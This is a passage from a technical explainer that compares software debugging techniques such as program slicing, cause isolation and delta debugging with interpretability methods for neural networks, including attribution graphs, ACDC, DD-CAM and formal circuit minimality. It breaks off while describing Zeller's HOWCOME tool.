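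Software has a milder version of this problem. The last write to a variable is often only a copy of a value computed elsewhere. *Explaining Dataflow In Pernosco* (O'Callahan, 2019) describes a debugger built on rr that follows such copies back to their origin but stops when it reaches arithmetic. O'Callahan sees no fundamental reason to stop there, although longer explanations would be harder to display. Every write to a residual stream is an addition, so the same method would stop at its first step. Finding out why layer 20 added 2.5 requires following many inputs at once, which is the task of dependence tracing.

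The software writes each generated token at a known step and never changes it, so stepping back to an earlier token is more informative than stepping back to an earlier layer.

### Branching from an intermediate sentence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A researcher can cut this text after any sentence, keep the cache up to that point, and let the model continue with new random draws. Unlike replay, which must reproduce the first run exactly, this branching keeps the starting point and changes what follows. Pothier and Tanter note that Lewis's debugger could similarly resume a program from any past moment with changed values.

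*Thought Anchors* (2025) uses branching to measure how much a sentence affects the model's final answer. It compares the answers across 100 continuations in which the model writes either the original sentence or one with a different meaning. Suppose 80 of 100 continuations reach the correct answer with the original sentence, and 45 of 100 do so with a replacement. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. At this sample size, a 5-point effect would be too small to distinguish from chance. The most influential sentences typically made a plan or backtracked from an earlier step.

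Reading a model's reasoning can't establish which steps determined its answer, because the text contains only one of the paths the model could have taken. A long calculation may look decisive even if the model would have given the same answer without it. If 97 of 100 continuations sampled from just before the calculation end in the same answer, the answer was largely settled by then. Reading also doesn't show how close the model came to a different answer, for example when the answer depended on a short remark, such as "wait, check the units", that is absent from most other runs.

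Branching can make an important sentence seem unimportant, because after the researcher removes it, the model may make the same point two sentences later. *Thought Branches* (2025) addresses this by resampling repeatedly to measure a sentence's resilience. A replacement written by hand can also mislead, since the model may react to a sentence it would never have produced. Branching also takes considerable compute. For a text of 150 sentences and 5,000 tokens, 100 continuations from every sentence come to roughly 37 million tokens if each continuation is about as long as the text it replaces.

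*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses branching to correct mistakes. The model writes its reasoning in separate steps, with a marker at the end of each, and then identifies the step that went wrong. The software keeps the steps before that one and has the model write the rest again. This depends on the model identifying the right step. If the mistake is in an earlier step than the one it picks, every new continuation starts from text that already contains the mistake.

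## Tracing which earlier steps a result depends on

The line that last set a variable is rarely enough to explain its value, because that line used other variables whose values also need explaining. Mark Weiser, who introduced program slicing in 1981, defined a slice as all the statements that may affect a chosen variable at a chosen point in a program. To find out why `sample 11 14` prints a 0, a programmer could ask for the slice of `a[0]` at the line that prints it and ignore the rest of the code.

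A tool computes a static slice from the source code without running the program, so the slice covers every possible input. Korel and Laski later introduced the dynamic slice, which contains only the statements that affected a given value in one run.

### Dependence and cause

A slice can include variables that made no difference to the result. Zeller (2002), in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, shows this with one line of code:

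```
if p then x' := x * y
```

Suppose a line of code multiplies `x` by `y` if `p` is true and otherwise leaves `x` unchanged. The value of `x` after the line, `x'`, depends on `x` and `y` because the line multiplies them (data dependence), and on `p` because `p` decides whether the multiplication happens (control dependence). Zeller counts a variable as a cause only if changing it changes the result.

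| Run | x' | Static slice | Dynamic slice | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p true, x = 3, y = 2 | 6 | p, x, y | p, x, y | p, x, y |
| p true, x = 0, y = 2 | 0 | p, x, y | p, x, y | x |
| p false, x = 3, y = 2 | 3 | p, x, y | x | p, x |

When `x` is 0, the result is 0 whatever `y` is and whether or not the multiplication runs, yet both slices contain `p` and `y`. In the last row, the dynamic slice omits `p` because the multiplication never ran, even though setting `p` to true would change the result from 3 to 6.

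Causes are more precise than slices, but finding them takes several test runs, and they don't show the programmer which statements were involved. Slices show the statements but can be very large. Zeller wrote that a slice is often not dramatically smaller than the program itself. *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) reports a somewhat better result. Across every slice of 43 programs, the average slice found with the most precise method contained just under a third of the program. A third of the largest program, which had 136,000 lines, is still about 45,000 lines.

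### Why a network's slice contains almost everything

In a standard transformer, the scores for the next word depend on every token in the prompt, because softmax gives each token a positive attention weight. They also depend on every head and nearly every neuron, since each adds something to the residual stream. A strict slice could leave out only a few things, such as the experts that the router didn't choose and the last MLP's outputs at earlier tokens. To get a useful slice, researchers have to keep the large contributions and drop the small ones.

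Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) did this for image classifiers in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*. Their tool, NNSlicer, first computed each neuron's average activation over the training data. It then ran the image under study and recorded how far each neuron departed from its average, so that a neuron with a high value on every image would not seem important. Finally, it worked backwards from the output, adding the neurons and connections that contributed most to those already in the slice. This took about 40 seconds per image on a small network and 550 seconds on a larger one. The slices were distinctive enough to be used to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the classifier. A detector based on the slices caught all the adversarial images, and 83% of the images it flagged were adversarial. But these results don't show that a person could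 read a slice and understand the decision.

The cut-off matters a great deal when contributions have opposite signs. Suppose a model repeats a user's false claim about a date, and the wrong year beats the correct one by 1.3 points. These contributions make up the difference:

| Component | Contribution to the wrong year's lead |
|---|---|
| Head that copies the user's year | +3.0 |
| MLP that recalls the correct year | −2.8 |
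| Head that passes on the correct year | −0.9 |
| 20 other components, 0.1 each | +2.0 |
| Total | +1.3 |

The explanation changes with the size of the smallest contribution the researcher keeps, whatever its sign:

| Smallest size kept | Components kept | Sum | What the slice suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 1 | +3.0 | The model copied the user |
| 2.0 | 2 | +0.2 | Copying narrowly outweighed recall |
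| 0.5 | 3 | −0.7 | The model should have given the correct year |
| 0.1 | 23 | +1.3 | Many small contributions tipped the balance |

Adding the third component makes the slice more complete but also makes it produce the wrong answer. Keeping only positive contributions would hide that the model had recalled the correct year. Zhang and colleagues criticised an earlier slicing method for ignoring negative contributions.

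### How to build an attribution graph

Superposition makes neurons poor units for a slice. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses features instead, building an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph resembles a dynamic slice because it describes one run. Its nodes include the prompt's tokens, the features active on that prompt and the likely next words. Each edge shows how much one node directly contributes to another.

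To get the features, the researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation, whereas a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

```
a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ)                    strengths of the features at layer ℓ
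ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ · a_1 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ · a_ℓ      predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ
```

JumpReLU sets every strength below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, and about 235 of them were active at a typical token.

Replacing the MLPs with the features gives a replacement model that, on its own, only roughly matches the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for a small 18-layer model on prompts where the original predicted the correct next token with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement predicted the same token as the original on 50% of them. To make the outputs match exactly for each prompt they study, they add a constant correction wherever the transcoder's prediction is off. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which contribute to later nodes but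 have no inputs, so the trace stops when it reaches one.

The researchers also freeze the attention weights and the rescaling factors at the values the model computed for this prompt. Between one feature and the next, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain, so each contribution has an exact size:

```
contribution of s to t = a_s · w_s→t
```

The weight *w*<sub>s→t</sub> combines every route from feature *s* to feature *t* that goes through the residual stream and the attention heads without passing through another feature. If *s* has strength 4 and the weight is 0.5, *s* contributes 2 to *t*. The contributions to a feature add up to its input before JumpReLU.

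Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The researchers take the absolute value of every contribution and scale each node's inputs to sum to 1. With these numbers in a matrix *A*, they add up the influence along paths of every length:

```
influence = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I
```

If "Texas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "say Austin", which supplies 0.5 of the input to the output "Austin", that path has a strength of 0.3. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which leaves roughly a tenth of them. They call their thresholds arbitrary. For one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, the choice had these effects:

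| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes. Like the absolute values used for pruning, it doesn't show whether the remaining contributions favour the right output. In the false-date example, an 80% rule would keep the three large contributions and two of the small ones, which add up to −0.5.

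### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They labelled the features in the graph and grouped related ones by hand. "Dallas" features contributed to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also contributed directly to "Austin", so the model seemed to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

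To test this in the original model, they pushed the activations of groups of features below zero. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A graph that showed only an association between Dallas and Austin would not have predicted that answer.

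Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is a fixed multiplication in both the graph and the model, so Ameisen and colleagues say such an edge is "nearly forced" to pass. It is more informative to test whether suppressing feature A also changes feature C, which A affects only through B, and to measure the effect on the model's output.

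In a broader test on 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The average rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse many layers later. The output also often changed only when the researchers set features to several times their original strength with the sign reversed. The experiments therefore support a graph's main routes better than its exact edge sizes.

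### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they found only a small fraction of the model's computation. The one-quarter figure is their own judgement, and the published examples are successes, so it doesn't measure how often the graphs are correct.

Freezing attention causes many of the failures, much like keeping the data dependence on `x` and `y` while discarding the control dependence on `p`. The graph shows what information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to that token. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traced the second "Sally" to the first, which explains very little. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the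 Second World War, it likewise traced the answer "B" to the letter "B" in the prompt, without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this four months later. Before softmax, a head computes its score for a pair of tokens by multiplying both residual streams by a learned matrix:

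```
score = (features at current token) · W_QK · (features at earlier token)
```

Each bracket is a sum of features plus an error, so the score breaks down into one term for each pair of features. For "Aunt Sally", the largest terms suggested that the heads were attending to names in general and, more specifically, to the names of aunts or uncles. The researchers chose 3% to 10% of the model's heads and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally" when computing those heads' scores. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead.

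This method has two limitations. To keep track of which head carried a contribution, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so contributions through MLPs are no longer exactly linear. The breakdown also explains each attention score separately, although softmax makes the attention each token receives depend on the other tokens' scores. For example, a head may attend to "Sally" partly because no other token scored high.

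Like the dynamic slice when `p` is false, the graphs can also omit a cause. They show only active features, but a result can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. If the model invents facts about someone whose name it recognises, it may do so because these features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. Without such a comparison, a researcher would have to search through tens of millions of inactive features.

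Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. When the model refused a scrambled request for malicious software, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were errors, so nobody could trace where the refusal began. Cross-layer transcoders can simplify too much. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model repeats the step at each layer.

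### Use beyond Claude

In 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs. According to its PyPI page, the library can compute a graph for any model that has trained transcoders, display the graph, and change features to test it. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

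Graphs still take a lot of work to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person needs one or two hours to get the overall picture from a good graph, before any further tests. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups and labels features automatically to reduce this work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that process images and text, but human experts still derive the final circuit from the pruned graph.

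*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to image generators. It tested its graphs by removing one source of a contribution at a time and comparing the results with the graphs. The median rank correlation between the two was 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. Computing a graph for one of the larger models took an average of 46 minutes on a single GPU, far longer than a programmer would normally wait for a debugger to respond.

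### The same vector, read differently

An edge in an attribution graph depends on both the feature that sends a contribution and the one that receives it. Suppose a feature writes the vector (1, 2) to the residual stream. A component that reads along (1, 0) gets 1, one that reads along (0, 1) gets 2, and one that reads along (2, −1) gets 0, so the feature has no effect on the third component. A list of what each component wrote therefore can't show which later steps used it.

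Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, use this fact to interpret features from sparse autoencoders. Applied to a feature's vector *v*, the logit lens ignores how later layers respond. Query Lens adds those responses, using a Jacobian *J*<sub>k</sub> for each later attention block or MLP *k*:

```
logit lens:   W_U · v
Query Lens:   W_U · (I + J_n) · … · (I + J_2) · (I + J_1) · v
```

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each route to the output. The term with only *I* is the direct effect, and the others are effects that pass through one or more blocks. Query Lens uses the Jacobians from a single reference input, whereas the J-lens averages over many prompts. A second version starts from the direction a feature reads and works backwards to find the input words that would activate the feature.

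Lee and colleagues had each method list 25 words for a feature. To check the words it promotes, they forced the feature on after 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and found the 25 words whose rank rose most. To check the words that activate it, they took the tokens on which the feature was strongest in ordinary sentences. The table gives the average share of these words that appeared in each method's list, using the better of two logit-lens versions:

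| Model | Promoted words: logit lens | Promoted words: Query Lens | Activating words: logit lens | Activating words: Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 15.2% | 11.7% | 39.3% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 10.6% | 2.1% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% | 3.6% | 21.7% |

Query Lens is clearly better at finding the words that activate a feature. Its improvement in finding the words a feature promotes is small, and the confidence intervals overlap on the two largest models. Query Lens still misses about 85% to 90% of the promoted words, so most of a feature's effect on the output remains unexplained.

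Lee and colleagues also propose that each layer reads features through its own small set of directions, which they call a channel. In GPT-2 Small, they took 1,000 features from each layer and calculated how every later layer would respond to them. For each of the 66 pairs of layers, they fitted a matrix that predicted the response from the feature using 64 of the model's 768 dimensions. The matrices overlapped strongly when they shared a receiving layer, whichever layer the features came from, and much less when they did not.

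However, they measured the overlap between the matrices' column spaces, which contain the responses a layer writes back. The directions a layer reads along are in the row spaces. Two layers could read the same part of a feature and write their responses in different directions, and the measured overlap would still be low. The result is better evidence that layers write in different directions than that they read along different ones.

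## Delta debugging: finding the smallest set of parts that matters

A slice shows which parts of a program could have affected a result, but not which parts are necessary for the failure. Delta debugging tests this by removing parts of a failing input and rerunning the program. If the failure still occurs, it leaves those parts out.

Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* describes a test on Mozilla, Firefox's predecessor. A user had reported that it crashed when printing a web page, and Zeller recorded 95 user actions that reproduced the crash. After 82 automated runs, only three actions were left: pressing P while holding Alt, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. The page had 896 lines of HTML, and another 57 runs cut it to one line. A character-by-character search then reduced that line to `<SELECT>`, the tag for a drop-down menu. The bug could then be reported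 simply as a crash when printing a page that contains `<SELECT>`.

### Splitting, testing and refining

The algorithm, called ddmin, first splits the input into two halves and tests each one. If neither half fails, ddmin splits the input into smaller groups. It tests each group alone, then each group's complement, which is everything except that group.

```
ddmin(parts, n):                      # start with n = 2
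    split parts into n groups of similar size
    if a group fails by itself:       return ddmin(group, 2)
    if parts minus a group fails:     return ddmin(parts minus group, max(n − 1, 2))
    if n < number of parts:           return ddmin(parts, min(2n, number of parts))
    return parts
```

Suppose an input has eight lines, and the program fails only if lines 1, 7 and 8 are all present:

| Number of groups | What ddmin can remove | Lines left |
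|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing | 1 to 8 |
| 4 | Lines 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 3 | Lines 5 and 6 | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
| 2 | Nothing | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
| 4 | Line 2 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 3 | Nothing | 1, 7, 8 |

The result of ddmin is 1-minimal, meaning that the failure disappears if any single part is removed. A 1-minimal input isn't always the smallest that fails, because the failure might remain if two parts are removed together. Guaranteeing the smallest could require testing all 2<sup>n</sup> subsets of *n* parts.

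In the worst case, ddmin needs *n*² + 3*n* tests. If a single part causes the failure whatever else is present, it needs at most 2 log<sub>2</sub> *n*. For 896 lines, those limits are 805,504 tests and about 20, so the 57 runs for Mozilla were close to the best case. Cutting a program that crashed the GNU C compiler from 755 characters to 77 took more than 730 tests, because most deletions left invalid C.

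A test can also have an unresolved outcome, which is neither the original failure nor a pass. This matters when an input can fail in several ways. Zeller fed random characters to the Unix program `flex` and shrank the inputs that crashed it. One input shrank to 2,121 characters when any crash counted, but only to 6,749 when the crash had to happen at the same place in the code as the original. The looser test had let the search move to a different failure.

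Another version of the algorithm, dd, shrinks the failing input while enlarging a passing one, until the two differ as little as possible. It needed 7 tests instead of 26 on the last line of the Mozilla page, and the difference it found was the single character `<`. Zeller later applied this version to program state, treating the values of variables as the parts.

Delta debugging can also be used when the parts aren't text or the outcome isn't a crash. *SkillReducer* (2026) uses ddmin to shorten the descriptions AI agents use to choose a skill, which is a reusable set of instructions. The parts are the clauses of a description, and the test is whether the agent still chooses correctly. *SkillReducer* assumes that the test is monotone, meaning that adding parts to a set that works never stops it from working, but this is often false for neural networks.

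### Shrinking a classifier's evidence

Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) applied delta debugging to the internal components, or units, of image classifiers in *DD-CAM*. They looked for a sufficient set, meaning units that together preserve the behaviour when all the others are ablated. In a convolutional network, the units were the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each a grid showing where in the image some pattern occurs. In a vision transformer, they were the vectors for the 196 patches into which the model divides an image.

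DD-CAM removes a unit by setting its numbers to zero, then runs the remaining layers and checks whether the same class still has the highest score. The search has to preserve this prediction, just as delta debugging a program has to preserve the crash. DD-CAM tests only complements, and it starts again with two groups after every successful removal. When the search ends, it measures how much each remaining unit raises the predicted class's score and combines the units into a heat map of the image.

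The researchers tested DD-CAM on eight models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and compared its heat maps for 2,000 images with those of seven other methods. Across six measures and three groups of models, DD-CAM had the best average in 15 of 18 cases. One measure is how much confidence a model loses when it receives the heat map in place of the image. For the vision transformers, the average loss was 8.3% with DD-CAM and 13.8% with the next best method. For the three models with the simplest final layers, the lead was small, at 13.9% against 15.1%. DD-CAM took roughly 50 to 170 times as long as Grad-CAM, a widely used method based on gradients.

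DD-CAM was also tested on 1,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around signs of disease. Its highlighted regions matched the boxes better than those of any other method tested, with the shared area making up 26% of the total area covered by region and box, compared with 18% for the runner-up. Still, less than a third of the highlighted area lay inside the boxes. The boxes show where a radiologist saw disease, which may not be the part of the image the model used. If a model had learned to rely on a hospital's label in the corner of the image, a correct heat map would score badly on this test.

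The test is weak if it only requires the network's top class to stay the same. Xu (2024), in *Understanding Neural Networks Properties by Testing and Specification Mining*, used a version of ddmin to remove pixels from images of handwritten digits. When the only requirement was that the predicted digit stay the same, often just a few pixels remained, and the network's confidence fell to between 11% and 13% in the examples shown, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten digits. When Xu also required a confidence of at least 20%, 30% or 40%, more pixels remained and the digits were easier to recognise.

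A compiler rejects a broken program, but a classifier always outputs a class, even when the input contains almost no evidence for any class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the top class can have a probability barely above 0.1%. The test should treat such cases as unresolved.

### When one pass is not enough

In three of the eight models, the final layer simply adds up the contributions of the feature maps. Khadka and colleagues incorrectly say that these units don't interact and that DD-CAM can therefore test each unit once and still guarantee a 1-minimal set.

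Suppose a model predicts the first of two classes if that class's lead over the other is positive. The lead is the sum of a fixed bias of +1, a contribution of +3 from unit A and −2 from unit B. With both units active, the lead is 2.

| Step | Lead after removal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 1 − 2 = −1 | Keep A |
| Remove B | 1 + 3 = 4 | Drop B |
| Remove A again (not part of the single pass) | 1 | A can go too |

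The single pass returns A, although the model makes the same prediction without it, because A was needed only to outweigh B, which has since been removed. The problem can also occur when the bias isn't enough by itself. With a bias of −1 and contributions of +3, +2 and −3, a pass that tests the negative unit last keeps both positive units, although either one alone would be enough.

Adding contributions makes each one independent of the others, but it doesn't make the test monotone, because putting B back can reverse the prediction. One pass is enough if no unit reduces the predicted class's lead over any other class, but final-layer weights can have either sign. The simplest remedy is to repeat the pass until it removes nothing. For the other five models, DD-CAM uses the full search, which stops only after testing each remaining unit and finding that none can be removed on its own.

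### Removing connections one at a time

The best-known search of this kind for language models is ACDC, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The parts it tests are connections between components. Each attention head or MLP takes the sum of all earlier outputs as its input, so researchers can replace one of those outputs in one component's input and leave it unchanged for the others.

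ACDC works backwards from the model's output. For each connection, it substitutes the value from a second prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour. It then compares the resulting predictions with the full model's using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the substitution increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

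One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had already found by hand. The search was less reliable elsewhere, and in one case the result depended on the order in which it tried the connections. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, it did badly when it replaced the connections' values with values from other inputs, but it found the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

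ACDC also tended to miss heads that work against the correct answer. If the test measures only how far the correct answer leads the alternatives, removing such a head looks like an improvement. KL divergence can detect the change, but even with that measure, ACDC kept these heads only at very small thresholds.

ACDC applies the threshold to each removal separately, so small changes can add up. With a threshold of 0.001, a thousand removals could increase the divergence by almost 1. ACDC also never returns to a connection it has kept, so, like DD-CAM's single pass, it can keep parts that later removals make unnecessary. A separate test for 1-minimality can find these parts. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies a transformer that finds formulas to fit data, runs such a test by removing each component of a finished circuit in turn and requiring performance to fall by a set amount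 each time.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, a November 2026 survey, still uses ACDC to explain how researchers find circuits, and notes how much computation it takes to go through every component.

### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose a network has eight units and makes a certain prediction if unit 2 or unit 4 is active. The two units are redundant, and different experiments give very different impressions of them:

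| Experiment | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Remove unit 2 | Unchanged |
| Remove unit 4 | Unchanged |
| Remove both | Changes |
| Keep only unit 2 | Unchanged |
| Keep only unit 4 | Unchanged |

A researcher who removes one unit at a time from the full network would conclude that none of the eight matters. Later components can also hide a unit's importance by compensating for its removal.

A search for a sufficient set does find one, but which one it finds depends on the order of the tests. ddmin first tests units 1 to 4 by themselves, then units 1 and 2, and returns unit 2. DD-CAM instead removes units 5 to 8, then 1 and 2, then 3, and returns unit 4. Both results are 1-minimal and, here, as small as possible, but neither shows that another unit would also be sufficient.

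Zeller had the same problem with the page that crashed Mozilla. It contained several `<SELECT>` tags, and ddmin returned only one. In another experiment, he looked for compiler options that prevented the crash in the GNU C compiler. The search found one among 31 options in seven tests. He removed that option, searched again and found a second. The other 29 together did not prevent the crash. Researchers can do the same with a network by permanently removing unit 2 and repeating the search, but this can miss sets that overlap. If units 1 and 2 together are sufficient, and so are units 1 and 3, removing the first pair makes the second impossible to find.

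Distributed representations are an extreme case of redundancy. Suppose 100 neurons each add 1 to a score, and the model gives a certain answer if the score is above 60. Any 61 of the neurons form a 1-minimal set, so there are about 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> possible results. The search returns one of them, but its neurons are no different from the 39 left out. Removing any single neuron from the full network doesn't change the answer. The useful part to test here is the direction along which all 100 neurons contribute, but delta debugging can't find it because it only selects from the parts it is given.

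### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality. They illustrate them with a toy network that has two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and six parts:

```
v1 = x2      v2 = v3 = x1      v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2      v6 = 0
output = v1 XOR v2 XOR v3 XOR v4 XOR v5 XOR v6 = x2
```

XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, so two equal parts cancel out. The table shows a working circuit for each grade and what it takes to find one among *n* parts.

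| Grade | What it guarantees | Example | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one member is known to be indispensable | All six parts | About log *n* |
| 1-minimal | No single member can go | v1, v2, v3 | Up to about *n*² |
| Subset-minimal | No group of members can go | v2, v4 | *n* if the test is monotone |
| Smallest | No smaller circuit works | v1 | No efficient method known |

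The set v1, v2, v3 is 1-minimal but three times as large as necessary, because v2 and v3 can only be removed together. The test also isn't monotone, since v1 works alone but not when only v2 is added.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard such searches are in multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as the parts. They proved that deciding whether a circuit of a given size reproduces the network's output on one input is NP-complete, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The problem is harder still if the circuit must work on every input. The smallest circuit is also hard to approximate, and the problem remains hard in shallow networks. They left open whether a subset-minimal circuit of any size can be found efficiently.

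These results concern the worst case. Trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. Adolfi and colleagues also give a reason why ACDC often produces something useful. A fast algorithm is unlikely to find the smallest circuit, but it can find a quasi-minimal one, which reproduces the behaviour and has at least one indispensable part, though the others may be superfluous.

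### Circuits with proofs

Most searches test a circuit on a sample of inputs, but the circuit may behave differently on nearby inputs that weren't tested. Hadad and colleagues used a verifier, a program that can prove statements about every input in a continuous range. They ran the circuit alongside the full network on the same input and had the verifier prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount within that range.

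One experiment compared this method with ordinary sampling on small image models. It tested whether each circuit found by sampling stayed close to the full network on every image within a small distance of the originals.

| Images | Sampling: time | Sampling: parts kept | Sampling: circuits that hold | Proof: time | Proof: parts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
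| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

All the circuits in the proof columns hold, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. So the sampled circuits were usually missing a few parts that mattered nearby.

A proof can also cover every value the removed parts could take for a range of inputs, instead of setting those parts to zero. If this range is at least as wide as the one for the circuit's own inputs, and the removed parts may take their values in any combination, the test becomes monotone. This means a working circuit still works when a removed part returns to its real value, because the proof already covered that value. A single pass then produces a subset-minimal circuit.

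This solves the problem with units A and B. Suppose A can contribute anything from 0 to 3 to the lead once it is removed, and B anything from −2 to 0. Removing A could lower the lead to −1, so A must be kept. Removing B leaves a lead of at least 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, so B can be removed. A second attempt to remove A also fails, because B could still contribute −2.

Finding the smallest circuit requires a different search. Hadad and colleagues first look for blocking sets, groups of parts whose removal breaks every circuit. For a monotone test, the smallest circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set. In the eight-unit example, units 2 and 4 together form a blocking set, but a circuit needs only one of them. If the prediction required both, each would be a blocking set by itself and the circuit would need both. The researchers checked blocking sets of up to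 three parts to calculate a minimum size for any circuit. In some runs, the circuit from the single pass was that size, so no smaller circuit existed.

Scale is the main obstacle. Proofs took thousands of times as long as sampling, on networks far smaller than a language model. When the proof covered the removed parts, each circuit for the CIFAR-10 model took an hour and a half on average. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to scale as verifiers improve, but say current verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models.

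### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect search can't identify a single correct circuit if several exist. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test every possible circuit. In one network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that reproduced its output perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 different ways on average.

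Some of the 85 circuits are larger versions of others, since the full network counts as a perfect circuit. XOR is also an easy test to pass because it has only four input combinations. But choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one explanation, and the number grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers were widened from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 explanations to 910,000, counting only the sparser circuits.

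Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, up to about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of interpretations. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. These results don't establish how many circuits a language model has for a given behaviour, and nobody can test them all to find out.

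Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC partly by how well its circuits matched ones that people had found by hand, while warning that those circuits might be incomplete. If several circuits work, a search can find a valid one and still score badly on this measure. For this reason, *ApproxBrain* (2026), which looks for sufficient circuits in models based on maps of real nervous systems, rejects overlap with a single reference circuit as a main measure of success. It also describes its circuit sizes as the best found, not as proven minimums.

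When several circuits are each sufficient for a behaviour, a researcher can use any of them to predict the model's output on the inputs for which it works. Stopping the behaviour is harder, because disabling one circuit may leave another intact. Repeating the search with the parts in a different order is a simple way to look for alternatives. If one run returns only unit 2 and another only unit 4, neither unit is necessary, and the researcher can try removing both.

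## Swapping internal state between a passing and a failing run

Delta debugging can also compare two runs partway through. In 2002, Zeller used it on a crash in the GNU C compiler (GCC). The compiler crashed on a short file, `fail.c`, but not on `pass.c`, the same file without the characters `+1.0`. Removing those characters avoids the crash but doesn't fix the compiler, so Zeller wanted to know what the characters did inside it.

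His tool, HOWCOME, used GDB to stop both runs at the same place and list the values that differed. It then ran this test repeatedly:

1. Write some of the failing run's values into the passing run.
2. Let the passing run continue.
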